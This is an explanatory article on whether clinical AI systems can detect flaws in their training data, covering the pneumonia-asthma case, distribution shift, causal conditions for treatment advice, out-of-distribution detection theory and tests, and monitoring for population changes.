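# Can AI systems detect flaws in their training data, and should that decide how far they act alone in medicine?

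## What a clinical AI system assumes about its training data

A clinical AI system is a computer program that uses patterns in the records of earlier patients, its training data, to estimate something about a patient, such as a diagnosis, a risk or the likely effect of a drug. The estimates are reliable only if the records meet certain conditions, such as covering the kinds of patients the program will be used on. The program can check only some of these conditions itself, which matters for how much a hospital should let it do without a doctor.

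In the mid-1990s, a research project based in Pittsburgh trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, to help identify those whom doctors could safely treat at home. One method produced readable rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one rule gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients, although doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. A program that used the pattern to choose patients for home treatment could have sent home people who badly needed a hospital.

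The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and worried more about what else they might have learned, so they chose logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of findings. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but a person could see that weight and change it. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on the records of 9,847 of the project's patients, and it again treated asthma as protective. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed.

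The pattern is therefore well established, but its explanation is somewhat less certain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) attributes the explanation to doctors, who judged that asthmatic patients "probably" went straight to hospital or intensive care, and probably also noticed trouble with their breathing sooner. None of the findings given to the models recorded intensive care, so the data could not show whether the doctors were right.

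### From old records to a new patient

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes how the project trained its models on records from 78 American hospitals, covering patients who left hospital between July 1987 and December 1988. Each record held 46 findings, such as age, breathing rate and blood tests, and a label showing whether the patient died in hospital. A label is the answer that a model must learn to predict, and training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the labels.

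A model can fit its training records by memorising chance patterns in them, so the researchers used held-out testing. They trained on a random 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. The results looked good. About 11% of the test patients died, but among the 30% whom a model rated lowest-risk, fewer than 1.5% did. All eight methods came within one percentage point of each other.

Held-out testing can miss flaws that the training and test data share. The test patients came from the same hospitals and the same eighteen months as the training patients, and the same doctors decided on their care. A peculiarity of that care appears in both sets, so relying on the asthma pattern would have improved a model's test score. The model in effect treats a new patient as one more draw from the original pool, and its prediction reflects how patients with similar findings fared. Because a new patient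 may not belong to that pool, researchers also use external validation, which tests the model on patients from places or periods that supplied no training data.

### Conditions for a reliable prediction

Write X for everything recorded about a patient and Y for the outcome. P(X) is then how often each combination of findings occurs, and the condition that the patients are the same is:

P(X) in training = P(X) in use

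The pneumonia records did not meet the condition that training data resemble the data a system will meet in use. Cooper and colleagues estimate that over 3 million people a year in the United States get pneumonia and over 900,000 are admitted to hospital. The database covered only hospital patients, so it left out roughly seven in ten of those who fell ill, presumably the milder cases. The condition also applies to how findings are recorded. The database kept the most abnormal value from a patient's first 48 hours in hospital, but a doctor deciding on admission has only the first reading, when the same person can look healthier than in the records. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) describe an eye-care system that worked well on scans from one machine but not on scans from another until its developers added a step to standardise the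 images.

A clinical model needs representative training data, with enough of the kinds of patients it will serve, recorded in the same form as in practice. The mix of patients does not have to match exactly. If the model has learned the right risk for each kind of patient, a different mix changes its average error but leaves its individual predictions sound.

The link from findings to disease must also hold:

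P(Y|X) in training = P(Y|X) in use

P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome given the findings. It depends on how the hospital treats such patients as well as on biology. If a hospital stopped sending asthmatic patients to intensive care, more patients with the same findings would die, although the patients themselves had not changed. The probability can also change as diseases do. Challen and colleagues cite a model for acute kidney injury that produced more false alarms as the condition became rarer. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, add that a powerful model can pick up which machine took an X-ray, which doctor ordered a test, or whether the test took place at a weekend. Such a feature is a shortcut if it predicts the outcome in the training data but has no stable link to the disease.

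The labels have to measure what they claim to measure:

Y as recorded = Y as intended

In the pneumonia study, a patient counted as alive if the hospital discharged or transferred them, or if they were still alive in hospital after 60 days. Someone who went home and died the next morning was therefore recorded as a survivor. A follow-up study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, 2005), used a wider label that covered severe complications, death within 30 days and some admissions to intensive care. Under that label, an asthmatic patient whom intensive care saved could count as a bad outcome. Definitions also differ between the people who build a model and the people who test it. A widely sold sepsis model from the records company Epic performed worse when outsiders tested it, and Lasko and colleagues attribute part of the drop to a more careful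 definition of sepsis in the test data.

### Treatment advice needs more than prediction

Lasko and colleagues dispute the usual account of the asthma story. In their view, the model was correct about the question it was trained on, which was how likely a patient is to survive with usual hospital care. Its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive if sent home. Caruana makes nearly the same point when he says that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want to keep the asthma pattern. They disagree about the remedy. Caruana and colleagues would delete the asthma term or have an expert redraw it. That removes one visible danger, but every other weight in the model still reflects the risk of death under hospital care, so Lasko and colleagues' objection seems stronger.

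Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues note in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995) that a model trained only on inpatients has to assume that low-risk patients would do no worse at home than in hospital. Cooper and colleagues state much the same assumption, which was false for patients with asthma.

Let T be the treatment a patient received, and let Y_t be the outcome the patient would have under treatment t, whether or not they received it. To give advice, the system needs P(Y_t|X) for each treatment option. Records contain only the outcome under the treatment given, and three further conditions link those records to P(Y_t|X).

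One is the absence of hidden confounding, the distortion of an apparent treatment effect by an unrecorded factor that influences both treatment and outcome:

Y_t is independent of T, given X

If the pneumonia records had included people treated at home, home treatment might have looked safer than it is, because patients with family there to help would go home more often and perhaps also recover more often. Cooper and colleagues mention that a doctor would consider whether a patient has such help, but it was not among the 46 findings.

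Positivity requires that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment compared:

P(T = t | X) > 0 for every t

No patient in the pneumonia data had any chance of being treated at home. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would fix this, but Cooper and colleagues judged it unethical because some severely ill patients would be sent home. They proposed randomising the doctors instead, so that only some received the model's advice.

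The treatment must also be well defined, so that the recorded outcome is the outcome of the treatment named:

Y = Y_t whenever T = t

"Hospital care" fails this test because it covered both an ordinary ward and intensive care. Intensive care was itself a treatment in the asthma case, although people often describe the case as confounding. A history of asthma led to intensive care, and the findings did not distinguish it from ward care.

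If all three hold, the unseen quantity becomes one that records can supply:

P(Y_t|X) = P(Y_t|X, T = t) = P(Y|X, T = t)

The first step requires that there be no hidden confounding, and the second requires that the treatment be well defined. Positivity ensures that there are patients from whom to estimate the result.

A model can meet the conditions for prediction and still lead to harmful treatment decisions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about palliative radiotherapy, radiation meant to ease the last months of cancer. A hospital that wants to treat fewer patients reserves the therapy for those with the best predicted survival. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get the therapy, even though their tumours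 respond better to radiation. These patients now die even earlier, which makes the model better at separating short survivors from long ones. In simulations, the usual measure of that separation, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking, could rise by more than 0.1 while patients came to harm. The hospital had previously treated everyone, so its records included no untreated patients to compare with, and the therapy's effect could not be learned from them. External validation would not have exposed the problem, because it also measures how well the model predicts.

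### Four questions a system might answer about itself

Self-assessment is any signal a system produces about whether its output, or the data behind it, is reliable. The term covers at least four different questions, and answering one well is little evidence that the system can answer the others.

- Is this patient unfamiliar? The system compares a single case with its training cases. A scan from an unknown machine is an out-of-distribution input, meaning that it comes from a different source or kind.
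- Is this population different? Here the comparison is between many recent patients and the training data, and a difference is called distribution shift. Each patient may look ordinary while the mix has changed, as when a model trained on inpatients moves to a walk-in clinic.
- Is this correlation misleading? The patient and the population may both be familiar, and the model may still rely on a shortcut. Lasko and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm has no means of telling patterns of disease from patterns of hospital routine. It uses whatever predicts.
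- Is this treatment effect confounded? The answer depends on factors that nobody recorded, so the system's own records cannot rule confounding out.

An asthmatic patient with pneumonia would have passed a check for unfamiliar cases, because the training data contained such patients. A check on the population might have shown that outpatients were missing, but not how this related to asthma. The doctors recognised the problem because they knew how hospitals treat asthma.

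### Uncertainty, calibration and acting alone

Many systems report a degree of confidence, but its meaning depends on the source of the uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant data, and more data could reduce it. Caruana and colleagues, for example, had very few patients aged 95 or over, so their risk estimates for that group were imprecise. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however many cases the model is trained on, because two patients with the same findings can fare differently. Cooper and colleagues found that their neural network hardly improved after about 3,000 training cases, which suggests that most of the remaining error was aleatoric, though recording more findings for each patient might have reduced it.

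Challen and colleagues recommend that a system abstain from making a prediction when its confidence is low or the case is unlike those in its training data. This is sensible, but it would probably not have protected the asthmatic patients. The records held enough of them for several methods to find the pattern, and their death rate was low. A system could therefore have had high confidence in its prediction for a familiar kind of case, even though the prediction was unfit for the decision.

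Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. For a risk model:

P(Y = 1 | predicted risk = p) = p

A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so that 5% of the patients given a 5% risk of death die. A calibrated model may still fail to distinguish between patients. One that gave every pneumonia patient the average risk of 11% would be calibrated for the group as a whole. More importantly, a calibrated model can still rest on flawed data. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 asthmatic patients die in hospital and the model predicts a 5% risk. If held-out patients from the same hospitals also die at a rate of 5%, the calibration is perfect. But if 150 of the 1,000 would have died at home, the risk that matters for deciding whether to send them home is 15%, three times the prediction, and no calibration test on inpatients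 can reveal the error.

Good calibration after a model enters use can also be misleading. In the setting they analyse, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors begin to act on it is useless for their decisions. If treatment had changed in a way that affected patients, their outcomes would no longer have matched the model's original predictions.

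The harm from such an error depends on what happens after the prediction. Cooper and colleagues meant their predictions to be one of several factors a clinician would consider, so the clinician could disagree when an asthmatic patient was marked as low risk. An autonomous action is a clinical decision that takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case. Autonomy comes in degrees, but if discharge were automatic, the patient would go home before a doctor could object.

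## Recognising a patient unlike those in the training data

A system that acts without review needs a way to detect cases that its training did not cover. The usual method, out-of-distribution detection, gives each new case a score and flags the case if the score crosses a threshold. Developers usually have to choose the score and the threshold without examples of the cases they hope to catch, because they do not know what those cases will be.

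### How a detector scores a case

Most detectors reuse the clinical model. A neural network turns an image into a long list of numbers, its features, and the last layer turns the features into one number f_k for each possible diagnosis k. A formula called softmax converts these numbers into percentages, and the largest percentage is the model's confidence:

confidence = the largest value of exp(f_k) / Σ_c exp(f_c)

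If a skin model outputs raw scores of 4 for a harmless mole and 1 for melanoma, its confidence in the mole is about 95%. The simplest detector flags every case with low confidence. Variants use the raw scores or measure how evenly the percentages are spread. All of these methods rely on a network being less confident about strange inputs, but the percentages must add up to 100 across the diagnoses the model was trained on. A photograph of a shoe will therefore also be split between mole and melanoma, possibly with 95% for mole. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* describes the same danger in programs that classify tumours from chemical marks on their DNA. These programs can occasionally give a confident label to a tumour type missing from the reference data, even when developers have calibrated the score.

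Other detectors use the features and ignore the diagnosis. For each diagnosis c, the developer calculates the average features μ_c of the training cases and their covariance Σ, which describes how much the features vary and which of them vary together. The Mahalanobis distance d of a new case with features z is then given by:

d² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The detector uses the distance to the nearest diagnosis. The covariance term gives more weight to deviations in features that hardly vary among the training cases. The method needs only averages and covariances, which helps because developers usually cannot send the training data along with a model. *DIsoN* (2025) points out that such summaries lose detail, and proposes comparing a new case with the original data by exchanging model parameters between the site that has the case and the site that holds the data.

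A detector can also be a separate model that estimates p(x), the probability of an input x under the training data, and flags improbable inputs. Detectors also commonly use disagreement between several models trained for the same task as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

### A worked example of a threshold

Suppose a detector uses a single feature, the brightness of a scan. Brightness in the training scans follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A scan with a brightness of 125 lies 2.5 standard deviations from the average, so its distance is 2.5. The hospital then buys a second machine, whose scans have an average brightness of 120 and the same standard deviation. Of the next 1,000 scans, 900 come from the old machine and 100 from the new one.

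| Flag a scan if its distance exceeds | False alarms among 900 familiar scans | Misses among 100 unfamiliar scans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 286 | 16 |
| 2 | 41 | 50 |
| 3 | 2 | 84 |

No threshold keeps both errors low, because the brightness of the two machines' scans overlaps. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. At a threshold of 2, this detector misses half of the new machine's scans, even though its AUROC is about 0.86.

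A developer who knew that the new machine produced brighter scans could flag only those above 120. That would still miss 50 unfamiliar scans but cut the false alarms from 41 to about 20. A developer cannot tell from the training scans alone whether to watch for brighter or darker ones.

### What a detector can learn from familiar cases

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when a detector could in principle learn its task. The training cases all come from a familiar distribution, D_in. In use, an unknown share α of cases comes from another distribution, D_out, which the training data do not contain:

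cases in use = (1 − α) D_in + α D_out

The system must diagnose the familiar cases correctly and flag the others. If R_in(h) is the expected error of a rule h on familiar cases and R_out(h) its expected error on unfamiliar ones, its overall risk is:

R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

Detection is learnable if some training method gets ever closer to the lowest risk that any available rule could achieve as the number of training cases grows. It has to do so for every pair of D_in and D_out under consideration. Fang and colleagues prove that this requires:

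lowest R_α = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out

The condition requires that a single rule can do as well as possible on both familiar and unfamiliar cases. It fails when the two kinds of case overlap. In the brightness example, a rule that accepts every scan makes no errors on the old machine's scans, and a rule that flags every scan makes none on the new machine's. No single rule can achieve both results, because a scan with a brightness of 110 could have come from either machine.

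Some errors are then unavoidable, and the theorem also implies that the developer cannot find the rule with the fewest errors. The best cut-off would be a brightness of 110 if half of all scans came from the new machine, but about 121 if a tenth did. The old machine's scans contain no information about this share or about the new machine, so collecting more of them would not help.

Fang and colleagues prove that detecting unfamiliar cases is not learnable if there are no restrictions on the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar cases. For neural networks trained on a single familiar class, it is not learnable if even one possible pair of these distributions overlaps, meaning that some cases could come from either. They suspect there are exceptions when the familiar cases fall into several classes.

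Learning to detect unfamiliar cases can fail even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. For the neural networks studied, detection across all non-overlapping pairs of distributions is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital scans meet that condition, but there are so many possible scans that the result offers little practical reassurance. A more practical result applies when only a limited number of familiar distributions are possible. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single rule is almost as good as possible both on the familiar cases and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them.

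Part of this negative result depended on limiting the complexity of the rules, which left open whether a richer set of rules would solve the problem. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that it would not. They allow every possible rule and set no advance limit on the number of training cases, but detection can still fail even when familiar and unfamiliar cases never overlap. This is because any finite set of training cases is consistent with infinitely many pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. For example, between any two brightness values in the training data there is always another that has not occurred, which might be a familiar value that has not appeared yet or the exact value of the unfamiliar cases. They also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a perfect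 rule exists within a set simple enough for ordinary learning.

Garov and Chaudhuri also show that no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for all non-overlapping pairs. If one case in ten is unfamiliar, that limit is 9%, while a detector that never flagged anything would be wrong 10% of the time.

These are worst cases, and extra assumptions make detection possible. Suppose every unfamiliar case lies more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar case. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training case and flag the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar case, and its false alarms become rarer as the training cases fill in the familiar region. If the developer also knows a limit on the size of that region, they can calculate in advance how many training cases are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results when familiar and unfamiliar cases do not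 overlap and there is a known limit on how abruptly the density of cases can change. They suggest detectors may work in practice because real data have such properties.

A hospital cannot confirm a gap in its training data from that data alone, since the gap depends on cases it has not yet seen. Recognising an unfamiliar input is plausible for some errors, such as feeding a chest X-ray into a brain MRI model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) calls inputs from another kind of imaging "far" and diseases absent from training "near". Fang and colleagues consider the theory of near cases unsettled, partly because some of these cases probably overlap with the training data.

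A detector's results on cases very unlike its training data can be a poor guide to how it handles cases that differ only slightly. In *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026), a detector was 99% accurate at separating 50 brain MRI images from a set of 50 photographs, X-rays and non-medical images. Its developers acknowledge that brain CT scans or damaged MRI images would be a harder test.

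### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

The theorems concern what any detector could learn. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that common detectors fail even where familiar and unfamiliar inputs plainly differ. A confidence score measures whether the model is unsure which of its known labels to choose, and a distance score measures whether an input has unusual features. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source, and Li, Lu and colleagues see no simple way to fix this.

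A distance score can miss an unfamiliar image if the network hasn't learned the features that set it apart. In a small experiment, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. The distance score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network had not needed features that distinguish dogs from cats. By the same reasoning, a model trained to separate pneumonia from healthy lungs may lack the features that would make a tumour stand out.

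The larger experiments used ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three collections of unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the standard confidence score also accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average. Some familiar images received low confidence scores because they showed several objects and more than one label was correct. Confidence scores separated these from one of the unfamiliar collections with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The method also failed on text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of examples from a different data set at the same kind of threshold.

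Distance scores also depended on which features they used, a weakness that resembles the brightness example. When Li and colleagues kept only the features that best separated a particular unfamiliar collection, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But those features could make detection worse on another collection, and a developer does not know in advance which collection the system will receive.

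They also examined the usual remedies and found none of them sufficient:

- Combining confidence and distance scores helped with some networks and collections but gave no consistent improvement.
- Training a model to be unsure about a set of outliers improved detection in most tests. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered images of familiar objects, which is a serious cost in medicine, where scans from another hospital are often altered images of familiar diseases.
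- Adding an "anything else" category worked only for inputs close to the examples supplied. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but failed on hamsters and mice.
- Epistemic uncertainty would disappear with unlimited training data, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist, and in their experiment more data made detection worse.
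- Larger models trained on more varied data did better, but progress was slow. Even the largest left an error of over 5% on a difficult collection that no detector using its features could remove.

Estimating p(x) seems more direct, but it does not solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and the training data inform only the bottom half. Li and colleagues give the example of a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If a model learns the frequency of each breed and the two species are equally common, any one breed of dog is 100 times less probable than any one breed of cat. A detector would treat an ordinary dog as far stranger than a cat, which is useless for spotting a horse.

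Li and colleagues want new methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. For mild differences, such as images from another hospital, they would often prefer a model that handles the difference over one that flags it.

The argument shows convincingly that these scores are not general tests of origin, but it does not show that they are useless in medicine, and the experiments involved photographs and ordinary text. Some medical results are better. *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* reports that epistemic uncertainty completely separated familiar from unfamiliar scans for a model that outlines organs on prostate MRI. In *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict survival, differences in how the images were acquired changed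 the models' confidence, and its developers consider that change a useful signal. A score can evidently detect some kinds of difference, but success with one kind is weak evidence that it will detect another. A hospital may also care more about whether the diagnosis is wrong than about where the scan came from, and a model's uncertainty about the diagnosis is a sensible measure for that purpose.

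### Unfamiliar images and wrong diagnoses

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, tested both tasks on skin photographs and breast ultrasound images. They split the photographs by whether a ruler was visible and the ultrasound images by whether someone had added annotations. They trained networks only on unmarked images, using 90% of the 1,403 photographs without rulers and 90% of the 552 ultrasound images without annotations. They used the 250 photographs with rulers and 228 ultrasound images with annotations as unfamiliar inputs.

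They compared 16 detectors on two types of network. The table gives the AUROC of two standard detectors on one of these network types, first for separating marked from unmarked images and then for separating correct from incorrect diagnoses.

| Images | Detector | Finding unfamiliar images | Finding wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Skin | Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.62 |
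| Breast | Confidence | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Breast | Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.53 |

Confidence was almost useless for finding the marks, but it was generally better than distance at finding the errors. The two tasks differ because an unfamiliar image can be easy to diagnose, such as an obvious mole with a ruler beside it, and a familiar image can be hard, such as an unmarked photograph of a mole that could be harmless or dangerous. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would flag the image with the ruler but not the ambiguous mole.

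Anthony and Kamnitsas tested how the marks affected predictions by covering each mark with pixels from the same image and running the networks again. A ruler or annotation could raise a network's confidence, perhaps because it resembled a pattern the network had linked to a diagnosis. Some diagnoses were correct only when the mark was present. Discarding low-confidence predictions made the remaining ones more accurate overall, but among marked images it increased the share that were correct only because of the mark. Such a model could appear reliable until it was used on images where the mark no longer coincided with the correct diagnosis.

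Filtering by distance removed more of the marked images, but the remaining diagnoses could be less accurate. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both filters, which gave the most trustworthy predictions in their tests but rejected more cases.

The distance method would probably do somewhat worse in practice than these results suggest. Earlier work had shown that rulers are easiest to detect in a network's early layers, so Anthony and Kamnitsas measured distance there. A hospital facing an unknown problem would not know which layer to use. Three of the confidence methods had a similar advantage, because the researchers tuned them on unfamiliar images, but they still reached at most 0.69.

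### Tests on hospital patients

In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test, on a model that a cancer centre in Texas already uses to outline the liver on CT scans. They tested six ways of finding the model's bad outlines, using routine scans from 400 of the centre's own patients and from 100 patients scanned at 69 other sites in seven countries. Three readers graded every outline from 1 to 5, and an outline failed if most of them thought it needed major correction. There were 13 failures among the centre's own patients and five among the others.

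The standard confidence score detected nine of the 18 failures. Another score based on the model's output detected four, and none of the five in patients from outside the centre. The system already contained five versions of the model, each trained on a different selection of the data, and the researchers devised a method that measures how closely the surfaces of the five versions' outlines agree. It detected all 18 failures, with an AUROC of 0.97 on the centre's own patients and 1.00 on the others.

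It also raised roughly 70 false alarms among the 482 good outlines, so about four in five flags were unnecessary. Eighteen failures are too few to establish that the method misses almost nothing. A detector that missed 15% of failures would still catch all 18 in about one in 20 such studies.

The outside scans came from many more sites and types of scanner than the centre's own, but the model did just as well on them, with an average grade of 4.49 against 4.47. The common causes of failure were features of the patients, such as an enlarged left lobe, many cysts or widespread tumours. A detector that flagged every scan from an unfamiliar hospital would have produced many false alarms and missed most of the bad outlines.

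Setting the threshold also took work that many hospitals would struggle to repeat. Bennett and colleagues used scans from 400 further patients, on which a radiologist had found 52 failures. They warn that a threshold may stop working when developers update the model, and a hospital would then have to find a new set of failures.

The test results so far come from images and text, but many clinical models, like the pneumonia models, use tables of findings. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2023) offers a benchmark for detecting records in medical tables that are unlike the training data. In principle, a distance score can work directly on such findings and could flag a child's record sent to a model for adults, or a blood test entered in the wrong unit.

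Overlap is a particular problem in tables because they leave out so much. Someone at a walk-in clinic could match a hospital patient in the pneumonia data on all 46 findings, yet differ in ways that nobody recorded. No detector that uses only those values can tell the two apart.

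## Recognising that the training data do not represent the patients served

Suppose a group makes up 2% of a hospital's records and 15% of the people in its catchment area. The 15% figure has to come from outside the records, for example from a census, because the records would look the same if the group made up 2% of the population and its members used the hospital as often as everyone else.

Let S = 1 mean that a person enters the records. By Bayes' rule:

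P(X | S = 1) = P(S = 1 | X) P(X) / P(S = 1)

The records show only the mix of patients in the data, which is the left-hand side of the equation. They do not show the mix of people in the population, P(X), or the chance that each kind of person enters the records, P(S = 1 | X), and a change in one can offset a change in the other. With the census figure, the hospital can calculate that members of the group enter the records at about 12% of the rate of other people, because (2/98) ÷ (15/85) ≈ 0.12.

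### Missing people and missing measurements

An outside count reveals a gap but not its cause. Members of the group may have trouble reaching the hospital, or they may go to another one. They may also be healthier, in which case 2% could be the right share for a model that serves only inpatients. The training data are best compared with the people the system will serve, which for a screening programme means everyone eligible.

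The hospital also has to know which patients belong to the group. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied chest X-rays from Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in the ethnically diverse Canadian city of Mississauga. Trillium does not collect data on race or ethnicity, so nobody could compare the racial or ethnic mix of its patients with census figures.

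Researchers remove more people when they prepare the data. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) began with 186,266 photographs of the retina from Californian hospitals and kept 130,486, after excluding images too poor to interpret and those without a recorded diagnosis, sex or ethnicity. Cataracts can blur such photographs, so patients who had them were presumably more likely to be excluded.

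A group can supply a large share of the data and still get inaccurate results. Koch and colleagues trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage from diabetes) serious enough to refer. It found 79% of cases among Indian patients, who supplied about 5% of the test images, but only 66% among Latin American patients, who supplied 70%. The lowest figure, 50%, was for Native American patients, but it rests on 261 images, most of them probably of healthy eyes. The researchers built the network to study monitoring and did not consider it fit for clinical use.

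Hospitals may also collect less complete data on some patients than on others. The second version of Epic's sepsis model gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count result is available. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases at four health systems for this reason. If one group of patients waits longer for blood tests, the model will work less well for that group, even if its share of the records matches its share of the patients served.

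Labels can have the same problem. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so they counted patients with untreated sepsis as not having it. If doctors miss sepsis more often in one group, that group will look healthier in the data than it is. Comparing the group's share of the data with its share in a census would not reveal this error, because no patients are missing from the data.

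### Comparing new patients with old ones

Once a system is in use, the hospital can compare its recent patients with the training data. A detector that checks one case at a time is poorly suited to this because it can miss a change in the proportions of different kinds of patient.

A two-sample test looks at the proportions. It starts from the assumption that both samples come from the same distribution and measures how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. One common measure of the difference, called maximum mean discrepancy, converts each case x into a list of features φ(x) and compares the averages:

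difference = ‖average of φ(x) over old patients − average of φ(x) over new patients‖²

To find out what chance would produce, the program mixes the two samples together, splits them at random and measures the difference again. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, did this 999 times with 200 old and 200 new X-rays. If b of the random splits give a difference at least as large as the real one, then:

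p = (1 + b) / (1 + 999)

With b = 9, p is 0.01, and a hospital using the conventional threshold of 0.05 would raise an alarm.

Another method is to train a second network to tell old images from new ones, then test it on images it has not seen. If the two samples do not differ, the network can only guess, and on 500 old and 500 new images it would get about 500 right, give or take 16. A score of 560 would be strong evidence of a difference. A third method compares the diagnostic model's outputs for old and new patients. None of these tests requires the new patients' diagnoses, so a hospital can run them long before it learns how the patients fared.

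At the threshold of 0.05, one test in 20 raises an alarm even when nothing has changed. A hospital that ran an independent test every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

### When the patients match but the model fails

Suppose that 20% of patients at each of two hospitals test positive for a blood marker, and that nobody who tests negative has a particular disease. At the first hospital, 80% of patients who test positive have the disease, and a model trained there learns this rate. At the second hospital only 40% do, perhaps because another condition common in the area also raises the marker.

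| Per 1,000 patients | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Positive marker | 200 | 200 |
| Positive marker and disease | 160 | 80 |
| Model's predicted risk for a positive marker | 80% | 80% |
| Actual risk for a positive marker | 80% | 40% |
| Healthy patients treated if every positive marker leads to treatment | 40 | 120 |

A two-sample test on the marker finds no difference, however many patients the hospital includes, because the marker's distribution, P(X), is the same at both hospitals. The hospitals differ in P(Y|X). The model's outputs and stated confidence depend only on the marker, so their distributions also match.

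A few diagnoses would be enough to reveal the problem. Among 20 patients with a positive marker, the model would predict 16 cases of the disease, but the second hospital would find about eight. If the true risk were 80%, as the model predicts, eight or fewer cases would occur in about one in 10,000 such samples.

*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives an example of a patient population changing after a model is trained. A model trained to predict deaths from COVID-19 before there was a vaccine would greatly overestimate the risk once vaccination became common.

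Collecting diagnoses works only if the sample changes when the patient population does. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks its model each month on 90 men and 10 women, because nine in ten of its patients are men. If 8% of the alerts for men and 20% for women are false, the monthly check gives a false-alert rate of about 9%. If the hospital's population then changes until nine in ten patients are women, the real rate rises to about 19%, but a check that still uses 90 men and 10 women still gives about 9%. A two-sample test would help here, because it could show that the mix of patients had changed.

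### Testable learning with distribution shift

A two-sample test can show that new patients differ from those in the training data, but it gives no limit on the model's error. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) defines a kind of learning that gives one. The algorithm receives labelled cases from the training population and unlabelled cases from the new one. It either rejects, or accepts and returns a prediction rule.

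In the simplest version, one true rule f, from a class of rules chosen in advance, gives the correct label for every patient in both populations. The algorithm must then meet two requirements, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Soundness: if the algorithm accepts, then P(h(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for new patients.
- Completeness: if the new patients' findings have the same distribution as the training patients' findings, the algorithm accepts.

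An algorithm that always rejected would satisfy soundness but not completeness. When the populations differ, the algorithm may reject even if its rule would have worked. Klivans and colleagues assume nothing about how the new patients' findings are distributed.

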